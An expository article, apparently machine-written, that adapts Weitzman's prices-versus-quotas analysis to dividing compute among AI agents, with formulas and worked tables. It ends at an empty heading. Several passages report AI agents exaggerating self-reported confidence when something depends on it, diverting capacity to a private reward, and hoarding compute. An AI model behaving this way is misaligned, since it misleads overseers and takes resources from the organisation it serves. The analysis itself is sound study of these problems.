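# Prices or quotas for allocating compute when true needs are uncertain

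## Charging AI units for compute or granting them quotas

An organisation that runs many AI agents has to divide a limited supply of computing power among them. It can charge for computing power and let each agent or team decide how much to take, or it can grant each one a fixed amount. Economists call this the choice between prices and quantities. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) worked out which option leads to smaller losses when whoever sets the price or quantity is mistaken about the facts. His argument also applies to computing power, once some of its labels are swapped.

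Compute means processing capacity, measured in chip-hours, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) or money spent on either. The choice of measure matters little for the theory. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of agents that share one budget, uses tokens but allows time, cost or number of model calls instead, as long as the amounts can be added up and compared across designs. A unit is a team, an AI agent or a group of agents that uses compute for the organisation. The allocator is the person or program that sets the price or the quotas.

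OpenAI is one such organisation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These agents and the company's training runs need chips, and when one project gives up chips, others quickly use them. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, and an increase in the chips assigned to other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. So even where an organisation already owns its chips, a project that uses one for an hour takes up time that another project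 would have used.

A quota is a fixed ceiling on the compute a unit may use in a period, with no charge for use below it. A posted price is a charge per chip-hour (or per token) that the allocator fixes in advance, and the unit may buy as much as it likes at that price. To set either one well, the allocator has to know the marginal value of compute and its marginal supply cost. The marginal value is what one more chip-hour is worth to the organisation in a given unit's hands. It falls with slope b as the unit gets more, since a sensible unit does its most valuable jobs first. The marginal supply cost is what one more chip-hour costs the organisation, including the delay to everyone else. It rises with slope k as the machines fill up.

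### Why the allocator cannot see a unit's needs

The marginal value of compute is much harder for the allocator to learn than its own supply cost, and even the amount of compute a job will use is uncertain. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models four times each on 500 software-repair problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Runs on the same problem differed by up to thirty times in tokens, but on average the run that used the most tokens used only about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which used tasks from the same benchmark, reports a spread of only 1.34 times from rerunning an identical task description. Chance differences of this size should largely average out for a unit that runs hundreds of jobs.

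In the study by Bai and colleagues, the problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest, and a human expert could not reliably have told the allocator which problems would need more. Experts had rated every problem by how long a professional developer would need to solve it. The ratings agreed only modestly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 6.7 percent of the problems rated under fifteen minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

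An allocator that asks AI units how much compute they need will probably get forecasts that are too low. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and then forecast its own token use. The forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and they ran too low for every model. Two of the models also spent more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the job. Forecasts improved from one generation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models to the next, so they may keep improving, but *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still found underestimates in somewhat newer models. The study let five models work through each task with no budget limit, then showed each model the record of its own run up to successive steps and asked it to estimate a range for the remaining budget. In all twenty pairings of a model with a type of task, the model guessed too low more often than too high.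 On tasks that ended in failure, the models still mostly predicted success after 60 percent of the budget had been used.

Answers change when something depends on them, which was not the case in those two experiments. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents report their confidence in their own contributions on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reports decided whose contribution went forward, confidence rose by 0.218 over a neutral second report. A scoring rule that penalised inaccurate reports cut the rise to 0.070, but about half of the agents who could cross the selection line by exaggerating still did so. This is indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned the selection of contributions, not grants of compute. Still, an allocator who has learned to add something to every honest forecast might have to subtract instead if the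 forecasts became bids for a larger share.

All of this concerns how much compute is used, but the allocator needs to know how much the work is worth, and heavy use is weak evidence of that. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive runs often reopened and re-edited the same files. ITPro's *From tokenmaxxing to valuemaxxing* reports that firms are learning to trace spending to a workload, but that the link from workload to business result "remains a blind spot". A researcher who uses $7,000 of compute a day may be doing the firm's most valuable work or may have left an agent stuck in a loop, and the bill would be the same in both cases. A unit may also want compute for its own purposes, as in the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026),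 where an agent splits a firm's AI capacity between useful work and a private reward.

The spread of needs, σ, is the standard deviation of the allocator's error about a unit's marginal value. The studies above do not measure σ because they count tokens rather than measure their value, but they give good reason to think it is well above zero.

### With full knowledge the two rules agree

Suppose for now that σ is zero and the allocator knows everything. Let x be the compute one unit uses in a week, in blocks of a thousand chip-hours, and count money in hundreds of dollars. The marginal value of compute is 40 − 2x per block, so it starts at 40 and falls by 2 with each block used (b = 2). The marginal supply cost is 10 + x, so k = 1.

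If the unit could take compute freely, it would keep taking blocks until another was worth nothing to it, at x = 20. Its work would then be worth 400, the area under the value line. The cost to the organisation would also be 400, the area under the cost line, so the organisation would gain nothing from having the unit.

The best amount lies where one more block is worth exactly what it costs:

40 − 2x = 10 + x, which gives x = 10.

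At that point both sides equal 20. The work is worth 300 and the compute costs 150, so the organisation gains 150. With one block more or less, the gain falls to 148.5.

The allocator can reach this point with either a quota of 10 or a price of 20 per block. Under the quota, compute is free to the unit up to the ceiling and the tenth block is still worth 20 to it, so the unit uses the whole quota. Under the price, a unit that maximises the value of its work minus what it pays will buy until 40 − 2x falls to 20, which is also at x = 10. The unit pays 200, but the payment only moves between internal accounts, so the organisation still gains 150.

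Neither rule is easier to set, because the allocator needs the same two lines to find the 10 as to find the 20. Weitzman insisted on this against the common belief that prices require less information. With many units, the allocator can post one price instead of working out a quota for each, but he thought even that advantage was "a pretty thin reed" as the basis for a general case for prices.

The equivalence requires the marginal value of compute to fall as a unit uses more. If an experiment's second thousand chip-hours are worth more than the first, and the third more than the second, up to some limit, a unit facing a posted price will buy either nothing or everything up to that limit. A quota can hold the unit to an amount in between, but no price can. Weitzman set such cases aside, and large training runs may well be among them.

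The allocator may be wrong about the 40. If the unit's work is worth more than the allocator believed, the unit takes more than 10 blocks under a posted price, but under a quota it stays at 10 and leaves good work undone. Neither outcome is exactly right, because the extra work has value but the extra compute also costs more to supply. The price advantage, Δ, is the organisation's expected gain under the best posted price minus its expected gain under the best quota. It is zero when σ is zero, and otherwise its sign depends on the two slopes.

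### Weitzman's large organisation

Weitzman's 1974 paper opens with "a large economic organization or system", in some cases a whole economy, whose centre wants to control one activity for the good of the whole. The centre may give direct orders, or it may set transfer prices (prices at which one part of an organisation charges another) and let each part pursue its own profit. Pollution is one example among "a great many", though readers usually encounter the result as a rule about whether a government should tax emissions or cap them. *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2019) also concerns pollution, and examines permits that firms can save for later or borrow from the future. A company that divides compute among its agents fits the 1974 paper's opening description better than a government regulating pollution does.

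Weitzman thought that economists had a vague and poorly founded preference for prices, and he cited the behaviour of companies against it. He wrote that the price system "does not itself pass the market test" as an allocator inside private firms, which "almost never" allocate resources by setting transfer prices and relying on self-interest. Ford and General Motors had tried such schemes on a limited scale about ten years earlier and had gone back to ordinary planning.

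This is only one economist's view of corporate practice in 1974. Weitzman concedes in a footnote that the inference is not strictly sound, since a firm may exist precisely because its parts affect one another in ways that simple prices do not reflect. He also wasn't arguing for quotas, but wanted to remove any general presumption for either rule and then ask what would favour one over the other in a particular case.

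He gives a small example of a case that favours orders. An emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and branches of the military to supply them is wasteful, because some could fly more cheaply than others. Offering a set price per flight would attract the cheapest flights, but nobody could know beforehand how many would come, and too few would be disastrous.

In comparing prices with quantities, Weitzman allowed the centre to send only a single number, although the ideal message would be a schedule giving the right amount for every possible state of affairs. He judged such schedules too much work to draw up and too hard to follow, which may be less true when the allocator and the units are both programs. His comparison also matters only while the number stays fixed. As he noted, if the allocator could revise it continually and the units responded at once, the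 choice between the rules would no longer matter. A program that resets a price every minute comes closer to that condition than any planner he had in mind, though a job that runs for days will still respond slowly.

### Changing the labels

In Weitzman's main model, a producer makes something that the centre wants, such as clean air. The producer bears the cost and knows it best, and the benefit goes to everyone. A quantity then works better than a price if the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve, and a price works better if it is flatter.

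Compute reverses the private and shared sides of Weitzman's model, because the unit gets the value and the rest of the organisation bears the cost. The value of compute therefore corresponds to Weitzman's "cost" and the supply cost to his "benefit", so matching the terms by name gives the opposite of the correct answer.

In a footnote, Weitzman correctly adapts his model of production to the distribution of a scarce good, using gasoline as his example. The negative of the user's benefit replaces the producer's cost, and the loss from drawing on the limited supply replaces the centre's benefit curve.

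| In the pollution case | In the compute case | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air that a firm produces | Compute that a unit uses | |
| The firm's marginal cost of cleaning up, which the firm knows best | The unit's marginal value of compute, which the unit knows best | b |
| The public's marginal benefit from clean air | The organisation's marginal supply cost, including delay to others | k |
| Payment to the firm for each amount cleaned | Charge to the unit for each chip-hour | |

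Weitzman's mathematics still works when a unit's value from compute is treated as a negative cost. His cost curve has to bend upwards, and reversing the sign of a value curve that bends downwards makes it bend upwards. The price also changes sign, so the unit pays it, whereas Weitzman's producer received it.

After the translation, a posted price does better than a quota when b is larger than k, and worse when b is smaller. In the example above b is 2 and k is 1, which favours a price. Someone applying the original rule word for word would choose a quota, because the "benefit" line has slope 2 and the "cost" line has slope 1. It is safer to identify each curve by whose it is than by the words "benefit" and "cost". Weitzman similarly distinguished the function best known to the individual firm from the one only the centre can know, and said that neither has to be a cost or a benefit in the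 ordinary sense.

The footnote also covers the shape of the shared curve, which Weitzman called especially difficult for a good in short supply. If the organisation can buy or sell any amount outside at a fixed price, the marginal supply cost is flat and k is zero. For example, a company that can rent as many chips as it likes from a cloud provider at one rate can charge its units that rate and let them choose how much to use. If the company has only its own machines, the loss depends on what happens when units ask for more than there is. Somebody always has to wait, but the loss may be very large if some units get nothing and much smaller if the shortage is spread evenly.

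When the supply is known and fixed, Weitzman preferred resalable ration tickets to both of his rules. The centre hands out the tickets, and holders can resell them at the market price. For compute, this is a tradable quota, where the total stays fixed and the units divide it among themselves by trading. He also pointed out that such trading doesn't settle whether the centre should fix the total by a quantity or by a price. If a cluster cannot grow this month, its size sets the total, but an organisation that can rent more chips still has to choose.

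## Weitzman's calculation for one unit and for many

Suppose the allocator still estimates the marginal value of compute to the unit at 40 − 2x per block, but the estimate is now 6 too high or 6 too low. In half of all weeks the unit has more good work than usual, and the true marginal value is 46 − 2x. In the other half it is 34 − 2x. Only the unit knows which kind of week it is in. The marginal supply cost is still 10 + x.

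The best amount is 12 blocks in a high-need week, where 46 − 2x equals 10 + x, and 8 in a low-need week. The best quota is still 10 and the best price is still 20, but at that price the unit buys 13 blocks in a high-need week and 7 in a low-need week. The unit is therefore two blocks from the best amount under the quota and one block from it under the price, buying too much when need is high and too little when need is low.

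Marginal value and marginal supply cost are equal at the ideal amount, and the gap between them grows by b + k = 3 with each block away from it. The loss from missing the ideal amount by m blocks is the area of a triangle, 3m²/2, so the average loss is 6 under the quota and 1.5 under the price. The price advantage Δ is therefore 4.5, or $450 a week, since the example counts money in hundreds of dollars. The organisation expects to gain 150 a week under the quota and 154.5 under the price, compared with 156 if the allocator always knew the unit's needs.

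The result changes if the marginal cost of supply rises faster. Suppose it is still 20 at the tenth block but rises by 4 with each block, so that k = 4. The ideal amounts are now 11 and 9, because high need no longer justifies much extra use. The unit still buys 13 or 7 at a price of 20, since its needs and the price it faces are unchanged. The quota now differs from the ideal by one block and the amount bought under the price differs by two. The average losses are 3 and 12, so Δ is −9.

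### The formula for one unit

Write θ for the allocator's error, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The marginal value of compute is a + θ − bx and the marginal supply cost is c + kx. In the example a is 40 and c is 10. Let q be the amount at which the expected lines cross, and p their height at that point:

p = a − bq = c + kq.

Now let the unit use d blocks more than q (or fewer, if d is negative). At that amount the marginal value is p + θ − bd and the marginal supply cost is p + kd. Adding up the difference between them from 0 to d gives what the organisation gains by departing from q:

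gain from the departure = θd − (b + k)d²/2.

Under a quota, d has to be the same whatever θ turns out to be. The first term then averages zero and the second is a loss, so the allocator can do no better than d = 0, and q is the best quota. Under a price of p, the unit buys until p + θ − bd equals p, which means d = θ/b. Putting that into the gain gives

θ²/b − (b + k)θ²/(2b²) = θ²(b − k)/(2b²).

The average of θ² is σ², so

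**Δ = σ²(b − k)/(2b²).**

No other posted price does better than p. If the allocator charges p + e, the unit's departure from q becomes (θ − e)/b, and the average gain falls by (b + k)e²/(2b²). Weitzman derived the same formula for the average gain in the case of a producer, as Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″), where B″ and C″ are the curvatures of the benefit and cost functions. Substituting −k for B″ and b for C″ gives the version above.

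The formula can also be written as σ²/(2b) minus kσ²/(2b²). The first term is the value of letting the unit use more when its work is worth more and less when its work is worth less. The second is the extra supply cost from variation in use. When the cost line rises, a week of high use adds more cost than a week of low use saves. In the first example, the terms are 9 and 4.5.

A unit facing a posted price overreacts if k is above zero. It changes its use by θ/b when it should change it by θ/(b + k), because the price stays at 20 while the true cost of the thirteenth block has risen to 23. A charge that rose with use could correct this. Under a quota the unit doesn't react, so it falls short by the full θ/(b + k). The overshoot under the price is k/b times this shortfall, and loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss under the price is (k/b)² times the loss under the quota.

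| Slope of marginal supply cost, k | Ideal use in high and low weeks | Average loss under quota | Average loss under price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 and 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 and 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11.5 and 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 and 9 | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| 20 | 10.3 and 9.7 | 0.8 | 81.8 | −81 |

### Rented chips and full clusters

The top row of the table covers a company that rents all its chips at one outside rate. If the company charges the unit that rate, the unit picks the ideal amount every week, even if the allocator knows nothing about its needs. A quota can only move the unit away from that amount.

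The bottom row is closer to a full cluster, where an extra chip-hour for this unit displaces someone else's job and the organisation loses what that job was worth. The first jobs displaced are probably unimportant, but the unit soon pushes out valuable work. With k at 20, the organisation loses a hundred times as much under the price as under the quota.

Weitzman thought that such steep curves were common wherever work needs close coordination. His example is a specialised ball bearing that a large manufacturer makes for itself. If too few bearings arrive, the machines and materials waiting for them stand idle, so the firm loses far more than the value of the missing bearings. A training run that a dozen other projects are waiting for is similar. He also expected the shared curve to flatten over longer periods, as an organisation finds substitutes or buys from outside. So k may be very large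 for this afternoon's chip-hours and small for next year's, and the same company could reasonably use quotas for the first and a price for the second.

The best-known application of the formula is to climate change. *Carbon Taxes vs. Cap and Trade* (Stavins 2019) explains the reasoning of the environmental economists Newell and Pizer. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, so one year's emissions hardly alter the total that does the damage. Another ton this year does about as much harm as the one before, and this flat damage curve favours a tax. Compute differs because a chip-hour cannot be stored and an hour of congestion does all its harm at once. Climate economists' usual preference for taxes therefore gives little guidance about a busy cluster.

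The effect of b, the slope of the unit's own line, is less obvious. If b is very large, the unit has little use for anything but a particular amount, as with a nightly test suite that needs ten blocks and would waste an eleventh. Price and quota then lead to nearly the same use, and Δ is close to zero. If b is very small, the unit has many jobs of about equal worth, and a small mistake in the price makes it run almost all of them or almost none. If k is still 1 and the expected lines still cross at ten blocks and a price of 20, a unit with b = 0.6 buys 20 blocks in one week and none in the next, and Δ is −20.

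For a given k, the price does best when b = 2k, as in the first example. Δ can never rise above σ²/(8k), here 4.5, but it falls without limit as b shrinks. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and wrote that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". An allocator who knows little about either slope and dislikes large losses has some reason to start with a quota.

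### When the allocator is also wrong about supply

So far the allocator has known its own costs. Suppose instead that the marginal supply cost turns out to be η higher than it believed, where η averages zero. The gain from departing from q becomes (θ − η)d − (b + k)d²/2. The unit knows nothing of η and still chooses d = θ/b, so the only new term in the price advantage is −ηθ/b. Taking averages,

Δ = σ²(b − k)/(2b²) − Cov(θ, η)/b,

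where the covariance Cov(θ, η) is the average of θ times η. If the two errors are independent, the covariance is zero and Δ is what it was before.

An error about supply costs that is independent of the unit's needs adds the same average loss under both rules. In the first example, suppose the estimated supply cost is off by 6 in either direction. The average loss rises from 6 to 12 under the quota and from 1.5 to 7.5 under the price, so the difference is still 4.5. Better knowledge of supply costs would help the allocator set either the quota or the price, but would not help it choose between them.

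The choice does change if the unit's needs peak when compute is scarce. In the extreme case, supply costs 6 more than expected in exactly the weeks when the unit's work is worth 6 more. The ideal amount is then ten blocks every week, so the quota loses nothing. Under a price, the unit buys three blocks too many when they are most expensive and three too few when they are cheapest. The covariance is 36, so Δ is 4.5 − 36/2 = −13.5. A much weaker link would cancel the price's advantage. If supply costs 1.5 more in high-need weeks and 1.5 less in low-need weeks, the covariance is 9 and Δ is zero.

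An outage can create such a link, because it takes machines out of service and also sets dozens of agents to work finding the cause. A rival's new model can do the same, since it may prompt every laboratory to rent more chips in the same week, which drives up the rate. Cost and benefit can also move in opposite directions, for example when a new generation of chips makes compute cheaper and makes new kinds of experiment worth running. In that case a price does better than the simple formula suggests.

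Weitzman put the covariance term in a footnote, and it had little influence for twenty years. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that environmental economists had been wrong to treat uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant. With plausible numbers, correlation would change a recommendation for a price into one for a quantity, and he thought the opposite change was less likely. In one of his examples, ozone is harder to prevent on sunny days, when more people are outside breathing it.

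In his 2019 survey, Stavins describes a model of climate policy by Karp and Traeger in which new technology makes it cheaper to cut emissions both now and later. Cheaper cuts later mean less carbon in the atmosphere in future, which lowers the damage from a ton emitted today. So the cost and the benefit of cutting emissions today fall together. Karp and Traeger found that a cap did better than a tax in many cases, which made the choice between the two policies an empirical question again after many economists had considered it settled.

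Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, gives the condition for a model in which polluters gain from emitting and the damage depends on total emissions. Compute can replace emissions in this model without any change of sign. Let λ be the average rise in marginal supply cost when the unit's marginal value is one higher than expected. A price then beats a quota only if 1 − 2λ is greater than k/b. If λ is above one half, a quota is better even when the supply curve is flat (k = 0). That would apply to a company that rents all its chips but tends to want them when the market rate is high, if it posts its internal price in advance and doesn't change it.

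### Many units sharing one supply

Now let n units draw on the same supply. Each has a marginal value line with slope b and an error θᵢ with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two units have correlation ρ. The marginal supply cost rises by k with each block used, whichever unit uses it. Under a single posted price, each unit's use differs from its quota by θᵢ/b.

Each of these departures, taken by itself, is worth θᵢ²/(2b) before the extra supply cost. The average across all n units together is nσ²/(2b). The supply cost depends on the sum of the departures, and k/2 times the square of that sum is the extra cost of the swings. To average the square, count n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by b²:

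average squared swing in total use = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/b².

Multiplying by k/2 and subtracting from the value of the adjustments gives

**Δ = nσ²[b − k(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]/(2b²).**

When n = 1, this is the earlier formula. A larger example has ten units, with b = 2, σ = 6 and k = 0.5.

| Correlation of needs, ρ | Typical swing in total use (standard deviation, in blocks) | Value of letting units adjust | Extra supply cost | Δ |
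|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 1/3 | 19.0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 90 | 123.75 | −33.75 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 225 | −135 |

When needs are independent, some units buy more in a given week while others buy less, and the total stays fairly steady. Prices direct compute to the units with the best use for it, whereas under quotas a unit whose tenth block is worth 26 gets no more than one whose tenth block is worth 14. Weitzman called this screening by prices their great strength when there are many producers, since high-cost producers cut back and low-cost ones expand without anyone having to identify them.

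As ρ rises, more units want extra compute in the same week and the swings stop cancelling out. At ρ = 1 the ten units behave like one large unit whose marginal value falls with a slope of only 0.2, and the single-unit formula with b = 0.2 also gives −135. (A tradable quota would prevent the swings in the total.)

Weitzman concluded that having more independent units favours prices, which is correct for his comparison, where the same total activity is divided among more producers. If an organisation instead adds agents without enlarging its cluster, b and k stay the same while n grows, and any positive correlation eventually makes quotas the better choice. With b = 2 and k = 0.5, the switch comes at 31 units if ρ is 0.1 and at 301 if ρ is 0.01. If the organisation enlarges the cluster in step with the number of agents, k falls as n rises, and the critical ρ rises only from one third, for the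 ten units above, towards 0.4.

Weitzman showed that when errors are independent, the allocator can choose a price or a quota for each unit separately by comparing that unit's b with k. In his illustration, a regulator sets a quota for fish from a large lake, where the average cost of a catch hardly changes, and a price for fish from a small pond, where it rises quickly. In a cluster with k = 1, a unit whose value falls with slope 2 should pay a price, while a unit with a long queue of similar jobs and a slope of 0.6 should have a quota.

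### Units that are copies of one model

Weitzman expected ρ to be close to 1 when producers are much alike and use similar technology, and close to 0 when their costs are largely unrelated. Copies of one AI model are about as alike as producers can be, but ρ measures how strongly the allocator's errors about their needs are correlated, and copies can have very different jobs, such as tidying a database or running simulations. If each copy's need for compute depends mostly on its own task, ρ could still be low.

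Still, copies share some sources of error that human teams do not. An upgrade may let every copy finish tasks it used to fail, which makes extra compute more valuable to all of them at the same time. A flaw that makes one copy retry a failed step will probably affect the others. The allocator may also rely on the units' own forecasts, which Bai and colleagues found to be too low. It can learn to correct for a constant bias, but if the bias changes after an upgrade, every quota or price will be wrong in the same direction.

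With fifty copies, b = 2 and k = 0.5, a price does worse than a quota when ρ exceeds 0.06. So the allocator would have to be very confident that the copies' needs are unrelated before relying on a posted price in a cluster that it cannot expand. Using several different models might lower ρ, but this would need to be tested.

### What the formula assumes

The straight lines are an approximation, which Weitzman justified by assuming that the allocator's errors are fairly small. Karp states a related condition explicitly: the quota must always bind, and everyone facing a price must always buy something. In the first example, errors of 6 cause no problem, but errors of 24 do. The unit's marginal value in a low-need week then starts at 16, and even if compute is free, the unit stops at eight blocks because the next would be worth nothing to it. The allocator can therefore raise the quota to 18,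 the ideal for a high-need week, without the unit using 18 blocks in a low-need week. The best price is now 28, at which the unit buys 18 blocks in a high-need week and none in a low-need week. The expected gain is 219 with the quota and 243 with the price, so Δ is 24, whereas the formula gives 72.

The direction of the rule seems more reliable than the size of Δ. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, an earlier version of his paper on saved and borrowed permits, reviewed later work that allowed for curved lines, investment and other complications. He found that a steeper private curve or a flatter shared one still generally favoured prices.

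The allocator also has to know the slopes. Weitzman showed in 1974 that uncertainty about the private slope helps quantities. Suppose the unit's response to a price is on average 1/b, but may be stronger or weaker, and let δ be the standard deviation of the response as a fraction of that average. Then k in the single-unit formula becomes k(1 + δ²):

Δ = σ²[b − k(1 + δ²)]/(2b²).

This is because a unit that responds twice as strongly as expected adds four times as much to the extra supply cost. If the response is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the average, δ² is 0.25. In the first example, Δ then falls from 4.5 to about 3.4, which doesn't change the choice between a price and a quota. When the slopes are nearly equal, the correction can reverse that choice. With b = 2 and k = 1.8, the same uncertainty takes Δ from 0.9 to −1.1.

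Under a price, an allocator can learn b by changing the price and watching how much use changes. This is harder under a quota, because if a unit uses its whole allowance both before and after a change, the usage records don't show how much the extra compute was worth.

The price or quota also has to stay fixed for a while, and how long matters. Letting units carry unused compute into the next week, or borrow from it, loosens a weekly quota. In his 2018 paper, Weitzman compared this kind of flexibility with a fixed price and a fixed quantity over two periods, and found that one of the two fixed rules always did better than the flexible one. The compute example shows why. If a high-need week and a low-need week are next to each other, and the unit knows this in advance, it shifts three blocks and uses 13 and 7, as it would under the price. If both weeks have the same need, it uses ten in each.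 Carrying over therefore has half the effect of a price. Over two weeks it gains 4.5 when k is 1, compared with 9 for the price, and loses 9 when k is 4, compared with 18.

Units may also act on what they expect the allocator to do next. Pizer and Prest found, according to Stavins, that when a regulator updates its policy, firms' information and expectations about the updates matter more than the relative slopes. A unit that expects the price of compute to double on Monday will run what it can on Friday, and its purchases will no longer reflect what the work is worth that day. Clusters run by a program could revise prices very often, so this may be a bigger problem for them than for pollution regulators.

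The formula also assumes that each unit correctly works out how much to buy. Mistakes can weaken either rule. Aldy and Armitage studied firms that must forecast the price of pollution permits before they invest and repeatedly get it wrong. Firms know the price under a tax, so such errors are a reason to prefer a tax. The same would hold for AI units that had to guess next month's price of a tradable quota, but a unit with an ordinary quota has no price to forecast.

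Finally, the units must be small enough to ignore their own effect on the market. Karp models agents that are large enough to affect the price. These agents divide a total quota among themselves by bidding, and to lower the price, each bids a little less than a permit is worth to it. Because the agents' needs differ, some end up with too few permits and others with too many. Karp's formulas imply that this underbidding wastes a quarter of the gains from trading when there are three agents, but only about 1 percent when there are ten. The problem does not arise with fixed, untradable quotas, because units do not bid for them.

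Karp finds that when k is below b, having fewer and larger agents favours the price. Under a price, a large agent in Karp's model holds back because it suffers part of the damage it causes. Similarly, a team that fills a third of a cluster delays its own jobs when it takes more, so it overshoots less than a small team would. This reasoning applies to a team only if it bears the delay itself, counts that delay when deciding how much to buy, and wants compute only for what the compute is worth to the organisation.

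## Hoarding by units that want compute beyond their work's needs

A unit may want compute for reasons that don't benefit the organisation. Users of Borg, Google's system for running its data centres, buy more quota than they need to protect against later shortages. Staff at some companies run AI tools to raise a usage score, and the agent in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* diverts capacity to pursue a private reward. The hoarding motive is the extra value a unit places on holding compute, beyond what that compute is worth to the organisation.

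Fear of shortage is harder to classify, since the organisation also gains if an important job doesn't have to wait. It counts as a hoarding motive when reserving compute only changes which unit goes short. If two teams will need the same hundred chips in March and one reserves them in January, the organisation loses two months' use of them and one team still goes without.

### Hoarding under a quota and under a price

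Hoarded compute is the compute a unit holds beyond what it would buy at the going price if it considered only the compute's value to the organisation. In the one-unit example, the quota is 10 blocks and the price is 20 per block. In a low-need week, the unit would buy 7 blocks at that price. Under the quota it takes all 10, because compute within the quota is free and even the tenth block is worth 14 to its work. The extra three blocks count as hoarded, even though the unit uses all of them and has no hoarding motive.

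Hoarding does more damage under a quota when a unit needs less compute than the quota allows. With errors of 24 and no hoarding, the allocator could safely set the quota at 18, because a low-need unit would reserve only eight blocks. A unit that values spare compute at all will reserve the full 18 and leave ten idle. The best quota then falls to 11, and the organisation's expected gain drops from 219 to 153.

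Under a price, a unit hoards compute only while holding it is worth the charge. In the original example, if each block is worth 5 more to the unit than to the organisation, the unit buys 2.5 blocks too many at a price of 20. If the allocator knows about this motive, it can charge 25, and purchases return to their level without it. The same correction works with errors of 24, where the organisation still expects to gain 243 under the price. So a hoarding motive that the allocator can predict strengthens the case for a price.

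### Adding the motive to the formula

Weitzman's model contains no hoarding motive, and the extension that follows is this reference's own. Let h be the motive that the allocator expects and h + u the actual one, where u averages zero, has standard deviation τ and is unrelated to the unit's needs. The allocator raises the price by the expected motive, from p to p + h. The unit then buys until

p + θ + h + u − bd = p + h, which gives d = (θ + u)/b.

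The organisation's gain from this departure is still θd − (b + k)d²/2, because the motive is worth nothing to it. On average that comes to σ²/b − (b + k)(σ² + τ²)/(2b²). If the unit fills its quota either way, the gain under the quota doesn't change, and so

**Δ = [σ²(b − k) − τ²(b + k)]/(2b²).**

The expected motive h has dropped out, and only the allocator's error about it matters. That error causes a larger loss than an equal error about needs. When a unit buys more because its work has become more valuable, the extra work pays for at least part of the extra compute, but buying more because of a stronger hoarding motive brings no such return. Even a company that rents all its chips at a fixed rate (k = 0) now loses τ²/(2b) under a price, which was perfect for it before hoarding was considered.

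This example again uses b = 2, k = 1 and σ = 6, with an expected motive of 5 and a price of 25. If the actual motive is 2 or 8, so that τ = 3, Δ falls from 4.5 to 1.125 and the price is still better. If the actual motive is 1 or 9, so that τ = 4, Δ is −1.5 and the quota is better. The quota becomes better once τ exceeds about 3.5, well below the 6 by which the allocator misjudges the unit's needs.

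The allocator may also underestimate the average motive by μ, which adds μ² to τ² in the formula. If the motive is always 4 and an allocator leaves the price at 20 because it has not considered hoarding, it therefore loses as much as one that is off by 4 in either direction.

With n units on one supply, it also matters whether their motives move together. If r is the correlation between the errors about any two units' motives, the price advantage from the many-unit formula falls by

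nτ²[b + k(1 + (n − 1)r)]/(2b²).

For the ten units with b = 2, k = 0.5 and independent needs, Δ was 67.5. Setting τ to 3 lowers Δ to 39.4 if the units' motives are unrelated and to −11.25 if every unit has the same motive. Copies of one AI model may well share a motive because they share their training.

### The rule with less hoarding can lose more

The next table shows the four equally likely cases behind the τ = 4 result. It measures hoarded compute against purchases at a price of 20, because the surcharge of 5 only cancels the expected motive.

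| Need | Actual motive | Ideal blocks | Blocks bought at 25 | Hoarded under price | Loss under price | Hoarded under quota of 10 | Loss under quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 12 | 15 | 2 | 13.5 | 0 | 6 |
| High | 1 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Low | 9 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The unit hoards less under the price, 1.0 block against 1.5, but the organisation loses more. Nearly half of that loss arises in the last case, when the unit hoards nothing, because a surcharge against hoarding falls hardest on the units that hoard least. The unit's motive to hoard that week is only 1, but it still pays a surcharge of 5, so it buys five blocks when eight would be best.

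Hoarded compute is a poor guide to loss because it leaves out work that a unit should have done and didn't. It also counts every surplus block equally, even though a block adds more loss the further the unit already is from the ideal amount. At τ = 3 the two measures happen to agree, with 0.75 hoarded blocks and an average loss of 4.9 under the price.

For either-or errors like these, average hoarded compute is τ/(2b) under the price and σ/(2b) under the quota. An auditor who looked only for hoarding would therefore recommend the price whenever τ is below 6, but this would be a mistake when τ is between about 3.5 and 6. That interval disappears only if k is zero, and it widens as the cluster fills up and k rises towards b.

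### When units hoard most

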